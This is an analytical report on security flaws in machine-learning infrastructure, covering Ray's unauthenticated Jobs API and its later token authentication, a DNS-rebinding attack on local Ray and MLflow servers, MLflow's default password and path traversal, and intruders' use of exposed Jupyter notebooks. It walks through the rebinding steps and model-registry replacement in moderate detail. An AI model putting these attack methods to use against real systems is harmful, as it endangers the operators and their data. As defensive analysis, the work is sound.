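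Scanners would have had trouble with this flaw even without the tag. There was no safe version to recommend, so an accurate alert would have gone to every Ray user, including those with well-secured networks. The CVE description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two that Bishop Fox's advisory covers, although later versions had no token check either. Most importantly, the danger depended on whether outsiders could reach the cluster, which a list of installed packages doesn't show.

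Some of the gaps in the databases also had causes other than the dispute. OSV now lists the missing authentication as disputed and cross-references an entry in the Python community's advisory database that has a 2026 number. The dispute may not be the reason that entry came so late, because the same Python database added one of the file-reading flaws only in June 2026, and no objection had held that one up, since Anyscale fixed it in 2023. *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025) shows that Red Hat, which sells enterprise Linux, opened its own record of the missing authentication on 7 August 2025, more than twenty months after the CVE appeared. Red Hat rated the flaw high and did not explain the timing.

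The flaw behind both ShadowRay campaigns also appears to be missing from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects CVE records, lists seven for Ray and shows only one in CISA's catalogue, the browser flaw, which CISA added on 17 August 2026. CISA sets federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each flaw in the catalogue, and the most likely reason for the omission is that agencies had no update they could install to remove this one.

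Oligo overstated the case when it said, in a statement The Record repeated, that security teams around the world "had no idea" they could be at risk. Bishop Fox's advisory and Anyscale's reply were both public, and SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that some of Ray's flaws remained open because the vendor either did not see them as defects or did not want to address them. Security teams could have learned of the problem from the news, though probably not from their scanners. Even a careful reader faced obstacles. Bishop Fox at first swapped the CVE numbers of the missing authentication and the relaying flaw, and did not correct them until 4 December. Censys told its customers in March 2024 that Anyscale's advice on remediation was inconclusive.

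### From a port checker to a token

Anyscale first responded to the attacks in March 2024 by releasing a tool for finding exposed clusters. An operator runs a script on a Ray node. The script sends a list of the ports Ray is using there to an Anyscale server, which tries to connect to each port from outside. If a connection succeeds, the operator gets a warning.

Anyscale explained that the tool can miss an open cluster, because a firewall may forward traffic from a different outside port. It can also warn about a cluster that isn't open to attack, because it doesn't check whether the service that answers is Ray or asks for a login. Anyscale reserved the right to keep the addresses and open ports it received, partly to find out how common the problem still was. Ray's *Releases* shows that version 2.11, of April 2024, includes the check as a built-in command. The main weakness is that operators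 have to run the check themselves, and those who didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs had no reason to.

Ray 2.52.0 added the promised authentication in November 2025, the same month Oligo found the second campaign. piwheels dates the release to 21 November, although Anyscale later gave the date as 26 November. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) described the feature as fixing "a missing layer". The announcement came almost two years after Anyscale's promise and about twenty months after Oligo first reported attacks.

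The new check was opt-in, although Saglam wrote that it would at first be "opt-out", which normally means on unless a user turns it off. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design description for Ray's developers, lists "disabled" as the default. An operator who read the announcement, upgraded and changed nothing else still had an open Jobs API, and might well have believed it was closed.

Within days, VulnCheck, a security company authorized to issue CVE numbers, assigned this default its own number, CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh and rates the problem's severity at 9.3. The advisory classes the problem as an insecure default, since Ray's new token authentication was off unless users enabled it. Bishop Fox's earlier complaint was that Ray had no authentication.

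According to the change history at NVD, VulnCheck submitted the entry for CVE-2025-34351 on 26 November and withdrew it on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which oversees the organizations that issue CVE numbers. The stated reason was that the entry did not describe a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A second reason, that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, appeared later, probably on 9 December, the date that OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives for the last update.

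The two reasons for rejecting the 2025 entry are hard to reconcile. If an unauthenticated Jobs API is not a vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, CVE-2023-48022 should be rejected too, because it describes the same missing authentication. If the 2025 entry was redundant because CVE-2023-48022 already covered the problem, then the older entry presumably describes a real vulnerability. The catalogue now lists the 2025 entry as rejected and the 2023 entry as disputed. The rejection supports Anyscale's position under the CVE Program's rules, but those rules used the company's own security model as the standard, and MITRE did not test whether the default was safe.

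Anyscale changed the default anyway. Version 2.59.0, which pepy.tech's *ray* page dates to 2 October 2026 and still listed as the latest release later that month, partly turns on token authentication by default for local clusters. When a Python program starts its own small cluster, Ray creates a token and uses it. When an operator starts a head node by hand, Ray uses a token if it finds one on the machine. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. An operator who sets up a new server and overlooks the warning therefore gets the same open dashboard as in 2023.

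Version 2.61 is meant to close that gap by turning the token on for every cluster, including those with many machines. It had not come out by mid-November 2026, when the documentation for released versions still included advice to prepare for it. According to Ray's documentation for the development version, a head node will then not start without a token. Operators can still turn authentication off, but only by doing so on every node and client, and the head node will log a warning that anyone who reaches its ports can run code. If some machines use the token and others do not, the connection fails and never proceeds without authentication.

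A new default reaches existing clusters slowly. In the three months up to late October 2026, just over half of Ray's downloads were of eight versions from 2.53 to 2.58, all of which include token authentication but leave it off by default. These figures include automated downloads by build systems, so they don't show how many clusters ran each version, and 2.59 had been available for only three weeks. They still suggest that most new installations that autumn depended on the operator to turn authentication on.

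### How the shared token works

The token is a secret string that everyone on the cluster shares. An operator generates it before starting the cluster and copies it to every node and to every computer that will submit work. On Kubernetes, KubeRay can do this automatically and keep the token in the cluster's secret store. Each request to Ray must include the token, and the receiving service refuses the request if the token is missing or doesn't match the one the cluster started with. Someone who opens the dashboard in a browser pastes the token in once, and the browser stores it for up to 30 days.

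For an attacker who scans the internet for dashboards, this is a serious obstacle. A scan can find the port, but it cannot guess the secret. The token is much weaker against anyone who is already nearby:

- Ray does not encrypt it. Over an ordinary web connection the token travels in plain text, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it and submit jobs. Ray's documentation warns users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption, even with the token on.
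- It never expires. A cluster keeps one token for its whole life, and to replace it the operator has to restart the cluster and give everyone the new one. Until then, a former employee or a thief who has a copy can still get in.
- Everyone has the same one. Ray can tell that a request comes from somebody with the token, but not from whom. An administrator cannot shut out one person or let a colleague look at the dashboard without also letting them run code.

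Bishop Fox raised the last limit in 2023, when it pointed out that Ray's optional certificate-based check did not let administrators give anyone read-only access. Since version 2.55, released in April 2026, operators on Kubernetes can avoid this limit by having Ray accept Kubernetes credentials and apply the access rules that the administrator has written in Kubernetes, so people no longer need to share one secret.

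By default, Ray also stores the token unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory. Jobs run with Ray's own permissions, so a malicious job could probably read that file. An intruder who ran one job, perhaps through a poisoned software package, could then steal the token and use it to authenticate later. Malware that collects credentials from Ray clusters already exists and could collect the token too.

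The protection also relies on Ray's developers. Most of Ray's internal services inherit the token check automatically, but according to the design document, developers must add it by hand to each new service that uses ordinary web requests. If they forget, the new service will accept requests without a token on a cluster whose operator believes every service is protected.

### What Anyscale has conceded

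Anyscale's statements have become much more favorable to authentication. In 2023 the company saw some value in it "in certain contexts". By August 2026 Saglam was recommending it for every cluster, including those on developers' laptops, and describing isolation and authentication as complementary. Under the plan for Ray 2.61, a head node will not start without a token. That makes a missing token an error, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the lack of authentication was not a bug.

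Ray's documentation, however, still places the security boundary outside the cluster and states that the token "is not an alternative" to a controlled network. This is good advice given the token's limits, and Anyscale said the same in 2023. The company can argue with some justification that it has added a layer of protection without abandoning its security model.

Anyscale was right that Ray's missing authentication was not, strictly speaking, a bug, because the Jobs API worked as its developers intended. The omission was a design decision, and from November 2025 it was also an insecure default, because Ray then had an authentication check but left it off by default. But Anyscale made too much of this distinction. The decision was still a bad one, because it left a single firewall rule between the internet and every secret on the cluster. The strongest criticism concerns the period after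 March 2024, when Anyscale knew that attackers were exploiting the missing authentication and offered operators a port checker.

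## Is a server safe if it cannot be reached from the internet?

Anyscale defended Ray's lack of authentication by arguing that a closed network should keep untrusted requests away. A laptop running Ray with its default settings is a small closed network, since only programs on the laptop can reach the dashboard. Those programs include the web browser, which runs code from every site the developer visits. In November 2025, Ray's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that allowed a web page to submit jobs to Ray through the browser.

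### How a web page reaches a local server

Most web pages contain scripts that can send web requests, which browsers restrict with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as HTTP), a host name and a port. A script can exchange data freely with its own origin. It can send simple requests to other origins but normally cannot read the replies. For other kinds of requests, the browser first checks that the other server accepts them. Without this policy, any page could read the user's email from a mail site open in another tab.

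The rule compares names, not the machines behind them. The domain name system (DNS) translates each name into a network address, and whoever owns a name decides which address it gives. An attack called DNS rebinding changes the address while the page is open. Against Ray it works like this:

1. A developer who has Ray running opens a malicious page, or a page that carries a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the name of the attacker's site and gets the address of the attacker's server, with an instruction to remember the answer only briefly.
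2. The browser loads the attacker's page and starts its script. The attacker's site uses the same port number as Ray's dashboard, because the port is part of the origin.
3. The attacker changes the DNS answer, so that the name now points to the developer's own machine.
4. The script sends another request to the site it came from. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ray on the laptop. Since the name and port are the same as before, the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site.
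5. The request contains a job. Ray runs the command in it with the developer's permissions, and the script can read Ray's reply.

A firewall does not help much here, because the browser made an ordinary outgoing connection to load the page and the harmful request never left the laptop.

Jonathan Leitschuh, who worked out the rebinding step while at the security company Socket, demonstrated the attack by making a web page open the calculator program on a computer running Ray. The full advisory, OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), says the attack can take a few attempts but worked on several home networks around Seattle. Some corporate networks block DNS rebinding, though Leitschuh estimates that probably not many do. Free tools automate the rebinding.

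The attacker's domain name can also point to another machine on the developer's network. A browser on an office laptop could then submit a job to a Ray cluster that has no internet connection. Security researchers call such a browser a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate access. This version is probably harder to carry out, since the attacker has to know or guess the cluster's internal address, whereas localhost works on every machine.

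### Why the browser check failed

Ray's developers had anticipated attacks from browsers. A web request can include a User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending it, and for historical reasons all common browsers begin theirs with "Mozilla". Ray refused requests to submit or change anything if the header began with that word. A comment in Ray's code described the check as very weak but hard for a browser to get around, because scripts supposedly could not alter the header.

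The Fetch specification, the web standard for requests made by scripts, allows a script to set the User-Agent header to anything. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, so a malicious page open in those browsers could replace "Mozilla" with another word and pass Ray's check. Chrome did not let scripts change the header, which OSV attributes to a bug, so the attack did not work against Ray users who browsed with Chrome.

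As Saglam explains, altering the header was not enough by itself because the same-origin rule still protected Ray from the page. If a script changes the header on a request to another site, the browser checks for permission, and if it leaves the header alone, Ray's own check blocks the request. Rebinding made Ray look like the attacker's own site, so the script could change the header without triggering the browser's permission check. A researcher at Oligo Security had first suggested the header trick, and Leitschuh combined it with rebinding.

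Ray 2.52.0, which Anyscale dates to 26 November 2025, fixed the flaw. The developers kept the old test and added a second one, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-62593*, a security vendor's analysis of the patch. Saglam's statement that the release "replaced the heuristic with proper browser-origin controls" therefore seems too generous. Kodem's *CVE-2026-27482* describes the later check as a set of heuristics that also looks at the Origin and Sec-Fetch headers. Browsers add these headers to show where a request came from, and scripts cannot change them, so they are much better evidence than the User-Agent header.

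### Why a token stops the attack

The same release introduced Ray's optional token authentication, which also blocks the attack. A malicious page can still make the browser connect to Ray, but it cannot guess the token, and it cannot read a saved copy because browsers store credentials by site name. If the developer has logged in to the dashboard at "localhost", the browser does not give that token to a page from the attacker's site, even while the attacker's site name points to the same machine. The job reaches Ray without a token, and Ray rejects it.

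Saglam points out that this protection holds even if the header check fails or the browser misapplies the same-origin rule. It also does not depend on browser makers, who have been slow to defend against DNS rebinding. According to the advisory, they had known about it for 19 years before several browsers recently began to add defences, and an earlier attempt had been rolled back. The advisory's only example of the new defences is in Chrome, where this attack already failed.

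However, the token was off by default in 2.52.0, so most people who upgraded would have relied on the improved browser check alone.

### Has anyone used it?

On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 20 August to deal with it. CISA does not publish details of exploitation, and its entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "unknown", according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The listing is good evidence that attackers have used the flaw against Ray, but it does not show how often, or whether they went through a browser.

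Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, published by the security company Bitsight, is an earlier report of exploitation. RondoDox is a network of hijacked machines whose operators use it to overload websites and mine cryptocurrency. Bitsight's honeypots recorded the operators trying to exploit CVE-2025-62593 on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE entry appeared. The details of these attempts are much less alarming than their timing.

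The operators sent the request with a User-Agent header that began with "Mozilla", the one word Ray's code checked for. Godinho concludes the attempt could not have worked. The operators had made similar mistakes before. Their first known attack, in May 2025, lasted 12 minutes because they had sent the data in the wrong format. They tried 174 vulnerabilities in under nine months and used 84 of them on only one day each, which suggests they were testing whatever they could find.

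The attempt also did not involve a browser. RondoDox's operators scan the internet and send requests directly to servers that respond, so they could only have reached Ray servers that were already exposed. An attacker who can reach such a server does not need DNS rebinding, because its Jobs API accepts work from anyone. Although Bitsight matched the attempt to the newer CVE, it was effectively a failed attempt at the older ShadowRay attack.

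Godinho attributes the two-day lead to demonstration code that was public before the CVE entry, and infers that the operators watch for new research rather than waiting for CVE numbers. That is plausible. If Ray 2.52.0 was released on 21 November, the earlier of its two reported release dates, attackers also had access to the corrected code three days before the attempt.

Neither CISA's listing nor Bitsight's honeypots document a developer who lost control of a laptop through a web page. Such attacks would be hard to observe. A honeypot waits for connections from outside and does not browse the web, and a developer whose machine ran one unwanted command might never trace it to an advertisement. Still, the browser attack is less practical than ShadowRay was, because attackers cannot scan for laptops that run Ray on localhost. They have to lure people to a page and hope that some of them use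 Firefox or Safari and have an old version of Ray running. A website or advertisement aimed at machine-learning developers would improve the odds.

CISA's deadline rests partly on the assumption that a machine is safer if it cannot be reached from the internet, which this flaw undermines. A June 2026 directive tells federal agencies to prioritize patches by four factors: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (CISA, 2026). cyber.trackr.live's *Ray-Project Ray Code Injection Vulnerability*, a copy of the catalogue entry, makes each organization responsible for judging the internet exposure of its own machines. The entry describes the flaw as a danger to developers who use Firefox and Safari, but a laptop running Ray on localhost would not count as exposed, so an agency could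 reasonably leave it among the last to be patched.

The Next Web similarly advised readers to find any Ray installations, check whether outsiders could reach them, restrict access and upgrade. On a developer's laptop, only upgrading would have helped.

### The gap for DELETE requests

Saglam told users of older versions that upgrading was "the entire remediation". This was true of CVE-2025-62593, but version 2.52.0 still had a related flaw. Ray's browser check covered POST and PUT, the web requests typically used to submit or replace data, but not DELETE requests. A malicious page could therefore use DNS rebinding to delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, Ray's model-serving component. Ray 2.54.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-27482, and OSV dates the advisory to February 2026.

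The new flaw was less serious than the earlier one, with a severity score of 6.5 against 9.4, because a page could interrupt work but could not run code. The browser check was fragile because the developers had to list every type of request that could do harm, and they left one out even after a serious flaw had drawn their attention to the same few lines of code. The deletion functions were also open because they required no authentication by default. With token authentication turned on, a page would have needed the token to delete or submit a job.

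### The same flaw in MLflow

MLflow had the same weakness as Ray. It is an open-source program that records experiments, including the settings and results of each training run. Its tracking server, like Ray's dashboard, listens only on the local machine by default. *CVE-2025-14279* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that versions up to 3.4.0 did not check the Origin header and were open to DNS rebinding. A malicious website could read, change or delete a user's experiments. The entry does not mention running code, but an attacker could steal unpublished results or quietly alter the records a team uses to choose a model. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1.

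MLflow 3.5.0 fixed its rebinding vulnerability with a check that suits the problem better than Ray's original one. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* explains that the server now validates the Host header, which contains the name of the site the browser is trying to reach. After a rebinding attack, the browser is connected to MLflow, but the header still contains the attacker's domain name, so the server can detect and refuse the request. The default list of accepted hosts consists of localhost and private network addresses. Accepting private addresses is reasonable because rebinding requires a domain name whose address the attacker can change, and a request to a numerical address doesn't use one.

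The protection is on by default. According to MLflow's *Security Configuration*, an operator can turn it off with one setting, and it isn't available when the server is started with options for Gunicorn or Waitress, two alternative web-server programs. It also does not authenticate anyone, so another program on the laptop can put the right name in the header and use the server as before.

Unless the user has turned it off, Jupyter's default token should protect the server from a web page that uses DNS rebinding, for the same reason that Ray's token does.

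### What counts as inside the perimeter

Anyscale still tells Ray users to keep a trusted perimeter, but Saglam writes that every host and service inside it is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". CVE-2025-62593 extends that access to every browser on those hosts and every website their users visit, so a machine the administrator trusts may still deliver an outsider's request.

Saglam sensibly advises drawing the network boundary as tightly as the work allows, which reduces the number of machines from which an intruder could submit a job. Binding the dashboard to localhost, the tightest network boundary available, keeps out other machines on the network but did not stop this attack, which came through a page in the developer's own browser. Saglam also warns that a dashboard open to all interfaces on a developer's machine is reachable from the rest of the home or office network,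 and calls this "the exact position" from which attackers exploited the flaw. That contradicts Saglam's own description of the attack, in which the browser reaches Ray on localhost.

Operators are also harder to blame for the browser flaw than for the exposed clusters, because the flaw resulted from both a faulty header check in the software and Anyscale's decision not to require authentication.

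## What do attackers gain from exposed Jupyter and MLflow servers?

Jupyter is an open-source program for writing and running code in a web browser, and data scientists use it for much of their everyday work. Like Ray, it runs whatever code its users send it. But Jupyter has required a secret token by default since 2016, so comparing the two programs shows roughly how much that requirement helps. MLflow, the experiment tracker that shared Ray's DNS rebinding flaw, is closer to Ray because its login is still optional.

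### How an open Jupyter server gives a stranger a shell

Jupyter users work in notebooks, documents that combine text, code and its results. When a user runs a piece of code, the browser sends it to the Jupyter server, which passes it to a kernel. A Jupyter kernel is an ordinary process, unrelated to the Linux kernel, that executes the code and keeps its variables in memory for the next piece. Jupyter can also open a terminal in the browser, giving the user a shell, the program that runs typed commands, with all the permissions of the account that started the server.

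An intruder who finds an open server can open a terminal and run commands as the owner would, without an exploit or much skill. The intruder can also read whatever the owner can, such as datasets, scripts and saved cloud credentials. Blocking the terminal alone would not help, because code in a notebook can run the same commands through the kernel.

Jupyter lets administrators write authorization rules that separate reading, writing and executing, but by default none apply, so anyone who logs in can do anything. Even when rules are set, permission to execute code is roughly equal to having all the other permissions, according to Jupyter's documentation. Authentication is therefore the only real barrier to an attacker who can reach the server.

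### A safe default that people switch off

Version 4.3 of the notebook server introduced token authentication and turned it on for everyone who had not set a password, according to Jupyter. When the server starts, it generates a token and prints a link containing it. On a laptop, logging in takes almost no effort because the user only has to click the link, and a cookie keeps the browser logged in afterwards.

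Authentication takes more effort when another program has to connect. In *How Do You Disable Authentication*, posted to Jupyter's mailing list in December 2016, the user Necromuralist (2016) said the new default had broken a tool for using notebooks inside the text editor Emacs, and asked how to turn it off. The thread has more than 5,000 views. Anyscale was similarly worried about breaking existing clusters when it delayed Ray's token.

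An operator can turn off Jupyter's authentication by setting both the token and the password to empty values. Jupyter's developers advise against this unless something else, such as a login page in front of the server, controls access. Jupyter's *Config file and command line options* mentions one legitimate use, a service that deliberately lets anonymous visitors run code. An operator might also blank the token for convenience on a closed network and forget about it before a colleague opens the firewall.

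An open Jupyter server is therefore usually a misconfiguration, because somebody removed a protection that came with the software. The operator may not have removed it and could have copied a template with the token already blank, as happened with Ray's dashboard setting.

Only a small minority of the Jupyter servers reachable from the internet seem to be open to attack. In late 2024, Shodan listed about 15,000 reachable servers, of which about 1% were open to attack, according to CyberMaterial. CyberScoop reported that researchers at Aqua Security, which sells container and cloud security software, found around 150 open servers on Shodan, the same proportion. These counts identify servers by fingerprint and have the usual weaknesses of that method. Decoys probably make up a larger share of the 150 than of the 15,000, since researchers leave decoys open on purpose.

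Anyscale worried that adding a login to Ray would lead people to neglect network security, and the owners of some 15,000 Jupyter servers did leave them reachable from the internet, perhaps partly because they trusted the token. But about 99% of those servers did not let strangers straight in, whereas a Ray dashboard exposed in the same way would have accepted a job from anyone. Some of the 99% may still have had weak passwords or old software, but an attacker would have had to find such a weakness first.

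### What intruders did with open notebooks

Most of the evidence comes from researchers' honeypots. Bill (2023), a researcher at Cado Security Labs, described a campaign called Qubitstrike, in which an intruder with a Tunisian IP address connected to Cado's Jupyter honeypot, opened a shell through the terminal feature and downloaded a script. According to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*, the script installed a cryptocurrency miner, tried to stop rival miners and installed a rootkit to hide the malicious processes. It also added the attacker's SSH key, so that the attacker could return even if the owner secured Jupyter, copied cloud credentials and tried to spread to other machines over SSH.

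Cado had planted a file of fake cloud credentials on the honeypot and received an alert when the attacker tried to use them. Bill concludes that the attacker intended to move on to the victim's cloud account. The attempt is better evidence of motive than Oligo had for the first ShadowRay campaign. The credential theft in Qubitstrike could have cost a real victim much more than the mining, which was the visible part of the attack.

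Other intruders wanted the server's internet connection, which in a data centre is often much faster than a home computer's. Aqua Security's *Panamorfi* describes an attacker who used a honeypot notebook to download a tool for flooding Minecraft game servers with traffic, and who controlled the attack through the chat service Discord. Aqua had seen the campaign spread only through misconfigured Jupyter notebooks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) warned the public about the campaign on 6 August, but it relayed existing reports and doesn't add a separate sighting.

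In November 2024, Morag (2024), then at Aqua, described intruders who used Jupyter servers to capture live sports broadcasts and send copies to their own illegal streaming site, in *How Threat Hunting Revealed Covert Sports Piracy in Data Science Environments*. They used FFmpeg, a common open-source video program. Because FFmpeg is legitimate software, a tool that looks for known malware would be unlikely to flag it. Aqua saw "several dozen events" of this kind on its honeypots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Hijack Jupyter Servers for Sport Stream Ripping*.

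Morag blames misconfigured servers for letting the streamers in, while CyberScoop mentions unpatched bugs and weak passwords. The difference matters for judging the default, because a token stops attackers who rely on a missing login but not those with a working exploit. CyberScoop also relays Morag's warning that the data in the notebooks could be more sensitive than the stolen bandwidth.

Attackers continued to use exposed notebooks to mine cryptocurrency in 2025. In March, Gould (2025), also of Cado, reported a campaign that installed miners through misconfigured notebooks on both Windows and Linux. Later that year, Aqua Security's *AI-Generated Malware in Panda Image Hides Persistent Linux Threat* described Koske, a Linux program that showed signs of having been written with a language model's help. Koske's operators entered through misconfigured servers running JupyterLab, the newer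 version of the notebook interface, and downloaded two valid images of a panda that also contained hidden code. SecurityWeek reported that Koske selected a miner to suit the processor or GPU it found and could mine well over a dozen currencies. GPUs rented for model training are also good at mining some of these currencies.

In April 2026 attackers targeted marimo, another Python notebook, this time through a software flaw that let anyone who could reach a server run code without logging in. The security company Sysdig recorded 662 exploitation events (individual attacks, not compromised servers) in three days, according to CipherWatch's *Marimo AI Notebook RCE CVE-2026-39987 Exploited at Scale* (2026), and saw attackers finish stealing credentials within minutes of getting in. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update* adds that some attackers downloaded malware from Hugging Face pages with names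 that imitated real ones, and moved on to the victims' databases.

The marimo attacks looked much like those on Jupyter once the intruders were inside. The main difference for owners is that installing version 0.23.0 fixed the problem in marimo, while updating Jupyter doesn't secure a server whose token has been blanked.

None of these reports is a good guide to the number of victims, because the researchers saw mainly what happened on their own decoys.

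### ChaosDB, a notebook that opened other customers' databases

The most serious failure involving Jupyter was in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where researchers at Wiz found it in August 2021. Microsoft had built Jupyter into the service so that customers could analyse their data in a notebook next to the database. Every customer was meant to be able to run code in a notebook, so the failure did not depend on a missing login.

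Wiz's *Case Study* describes how the attack that Wiz named ChaosDB started. The researchers created their own Cosmos DB database with a notebook, which ran in a container. They found that C# code gave them root permissions on the host, and they then removed the firewall rules there. Microsoft had placed a network barrier on the same machine as the untrusted code, so anyone with root access could delete it.

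From there the researchers retrieved several internal keys for managing the service. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, they could use these keys to get unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand customers, and could have read, changed or deleted the data. Wiz stresses that an attacker needed no earlier access to the victim's systems. This is cross-tenant access, as in the Replicate attack, and the keys belonged to the platform rather than to any one tenant.

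Microsoft told customers that it had acted immediately after learning of the problem on 12 August. Its statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers*, said it had no indication that anyone except the researchers had obtained customers' primary keys, and that databases behind a firewall or virtual network had extra protection. The "several thousand" are therefore customers whose databases Wiz could have opened, and there is no evidence that a criminal opened any of them. But a primary key works as a long-lived password, so a stolen key would have remained useful until the customer replaced it.

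### What an MLflow server holds

MLflow mostly keeps records, and it does not run a stranger's commands as readily as Jupyter or Ray. It has three connected parts. The tracking server receives the settings and results of each training run and saves them in a database. The artifact store holds the large files a run produces, including the trained model, and is often a cloud storage service. The model registry is a catalogue of named models. Each name can have many versions, and a label called an alias marks one of them, for example as the version for production use.

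MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists the permission that a user needs for each type of request when the login is on. When it is off, the same list gives a fairly complete picture of what a visitor may do:

- read the settings, results and stored files of any experiment, and get the location of any registered model's files
- add false results to a run, change its tags, rename a model or move its alias to another version
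- delete experiments, runs, models and individual model versions

MLflow can restore a deleted experiment or run, but the list of requests includes none for restoring a deleted model. MLflow's AI Gateway also stores a company's keys for outside language models and forwards requests to those models, so a visitor who can use the gateway can run up the company's bill without seeing a key.

CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)*, a report from a company that collects attack data from its users, notes that MLflow also holds its own credentials for cloud storage and a database, and often for the machines that train and serve models. An intruder who gets from the experiment records to these credentials can reach those systems too.

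### An optional login and a public password

MLflow does not require a login by default. Operators have to turn on the login requirement each time they start the server. As with Ray, the server listens only on the local machine by default, which provides some protection. But most teams adopt MLflow to share results, which requires opening the server to other machines.

Even the login had an insecure default. When an operator first turned it on, MLflow created an administrator called "admin" with the password "password1234", and the documentation listed both. MLflow recommended changing the password as soon as possible but did not require it.

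Peter Girnus, a researcher at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told MLflow's developers about the password on 14 October 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), published the following February, states that MLflow had issued a fix. Yet MLflow still listed the same username and password in June 2026.

In between, another researcher got a different answer. In *The Password Was "password1234". It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, Gopinath (2026) describes reporting nine findings in late April, with the password at the top. The maintainers replied that the password was not a remote vulnerability, because an operator had to enable the login and then skip the documented step of choosing a password. They agreed only to add a startup warning, which arrived in version 3.12.0. Gopinath objected that they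 had confused the mistake an operator has to make with what an attacker needs.

Gopinath was right about the severity score. The score depends partly on which privileges an attacker needs beforehand, and an attacker who could read the documentation needed none. The maintainers had a better case on another of the nine findings, which let people insert shell commands into an MLflow command they were running on their own machine. They could have typed those shell commands directly, so the flaw gave them no new abilities.

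MLflow removed the default password in version 3.16.1, on 17 September 2026, eleven months after Girnus's report. According to Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), the developers listed the removal as a breaking change, one that may stop existing installations from working, and gave it a security advisory number. Like Anyscale, they changed the default after first arguing that it was the operator's responsibility.

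### From the tracking server to the host's files

When a user uploads or requests an artifact, MLflow combines the file name from the request with the path of its artifact folder. A file name can contain instructions to go up one folder. If the server does not check for these, a name with enough of them can point to any other place on the disk. This flaw is called path traversal.

Path traversal lets an attacker read files unrelated to machine learning, such as saved keys or the server's settings. It is worse when the attacker can write files, because they can then run their own code by replacing something the machine will run later, such as a startup script or part of a program.

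Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reports a directory traversal flaw in MLflow's handling of artifact paths that let attackers run code with the MLflow service's permissions without logging in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1640* (2026) describes a similar flaw, with a severity score of 8.1, in the function for creating a model. CrowdSec mentions another flaw that let visitors read arbitrary files without authenticating.

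The developers fixed these flaws, but the same mistake came back elsewhere. Version 3.18.0, released on 4 November 2026, fixed another path traversal in the storage of traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did, and added checks that stop model and trace identifiers from containing a path. MLflow has many functions that turn a name from a request into a location on disk, and developers have to remember the check in each one. Ray's browser protection had the same weakness when its developers forgot DELETE requests.

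### How a replaced model reaches other machines

Applications usually request a model from the registry by name and alias, such as the production version of a fraud detector. On an open server, an intruder can register a new version containing their own files and move the alias to it. The next time the application starts, it loads the intruder's model. Because the application's code hasn't changed, its owner may have no reason to investigate.

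The application may run on a machine that accepts no connections from the internet, but it trusts the registry and fetches the intruder's file itself. The replacement model can give wrong answers in cases that suit the intruder, and if it is in a format such as pickle, it can also run code on the machine that loads it. The intruder can then use the registry to move laterally into systems they could not have reached directly.

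MLflow's developers have made this harder over the past year. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 3.8.1* lists a fix for command injection through malicious model files, and NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* describes new ways to save models without pickle. According to Releasebot, version 3.17.0 tightened the checks on where a new version's files may come from, and 3.18.0 added a setting that refuses any code supplied with a model. Operators have to turn that setting on, so it does little to protect servers that were set up in a hurry and left open.

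An intruder could replace a model because of how the registry works, but neither CrowdSec nor the press coverage of attacks on MLflow in 2026 describes a case of this.

### What attackers have used against MLflow

In July 2026 attackers began trying to exploit a flaw in MLflow servers that had login turned on. MLflow's web server combines older functions built with Flask and newer ones built with FastAPI. In some installations, the permission check on the newer functions covered only the AI Gateway. The server found no matching rule for other requests to these functions, so it enforced nothing. A visitor without a password could list, submit and cancel jobs, read job results and add fake traces.

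OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026), an advisory on the same open job functions, explains that an attacker could run code only if the operator had enabled job execution and approved a job that performs sensitive actions. Fake traces are less dramatic, but they could mislead teams that use traces to judge whether an AI application behaves correctly.

CrowdSec considers the flaw worse for an administrator than having no authentication, because the login page makes the server look protected. This slightly overstates the problem, since the login still protected the older functions, including most of the experiment records, but false confidence was a real danger. Ray's design risks the same flaw. Its developers must add the token check by hand to each new service that uses ordinary web requests, and the MLflow flaw arose because someone missed the equivalent step.

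The fix came out in version 3.10.0 in February 2026, and the CVE entry followed on 15 May. CrowdSec started watching for attacks on 24 June and saw the first on 20 July. Over 17 days it recorded 352 attempts from 129 addresses. It would have missed any attacks between May and late June, so they may have begun earlier.

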